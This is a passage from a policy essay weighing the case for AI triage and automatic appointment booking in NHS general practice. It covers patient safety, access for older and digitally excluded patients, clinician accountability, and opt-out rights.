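| Older and digitally excluded patients will lose out | The phone line stays open, with fewer people on it | Facts about their waits, then values |
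| A clinician should make the decision | Clinicians help write the rules, and the patient usually sees one at the appointment | Mostly values |
| Patients should be able to refuse | They can have an explanation and a way to challenge the result | Values |

On missed problems, the Tony Blair Institute argues that the present system is dangerous too, citing a Royal College of Emergency Medicine estimate that about 300 deaths a week in 2024 were associated with long waits in emergency departments. This shows that delay can kill, but those patients were already at a hospital, and we can't tell from the estimate whether better GP triage would have saved any of them.

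Follow-up calls like those suggested for audits could test Silver Voices' concern fairly cheaply, if the clinician phoned patients soon after they finished the form and recorded which answers changed enough to alter the urgency. If answers changed more often among people over 75 or in severe pain, the practice could keep those groups out of automatic booking. The same clinician should also call patients who booked through a receptionist, because receptionists may misunderstand patients just as often. Software that processes free text might help, for example by recognising that "pressure in chest" can mean angina, but it can't detect confusion in a patient's voice.

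In replying on exclusion, Murray assumes that shorter phone queues help the people still in them. They do, unless App users have already taken the appointments. An audit comparing access routes would show whether that has happened. If phone patients waited a day longer while everyone else waited three days less, people would have to judge whether that was fair, and advocates for older patients might reasonably say it wasn't.

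The deepest disagreement is over whether a clinician must decide. If a trial found that patients were just as safe when nobody read their requests, that would largely meet the conditions set by Alamoudi and colleagues, provided the results held for each group of patients. It would not answer the RCN's objection that AI cannot replace professional judgement and that a registered professional must be accountable for each clinical decision. The NHS has already departed from that principle by approving an AI physiotherapist that treats patients unsupervised, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026). This is a weak precedent, however, because physiotherapy covers a much narrower range of problems than patients bring to a GP.

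Doctors' organisations also differ over how much choice to give patients. The BMA wants patients to be able to opt out of AI. The RCGP supports an opt-out for some uses, such as recording consultations, but where AI is part of a practice's "core operational or safety functions", which probably include automatic booking, the RCGP would instead offer patients an explanation and a way to challenge the result. This would spare practices from running two booking systems, while the BMA's approach would let patients refuse to have software decide how long they wait, however accurate it is.

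Supporters also make value judgments. Suppose a trial found that automatic booking saved a large practice ten hours of clinicians' time a day and caused one more late cancer diagnosis every five years. GPs could use those hours to see perhaps 40 more patients a day, some of whom would have cancers that the GPs could then find earlier. Researchers could estimate how many, but that estimate would not settle whether the practice may accept harm to one patient to benefit others.
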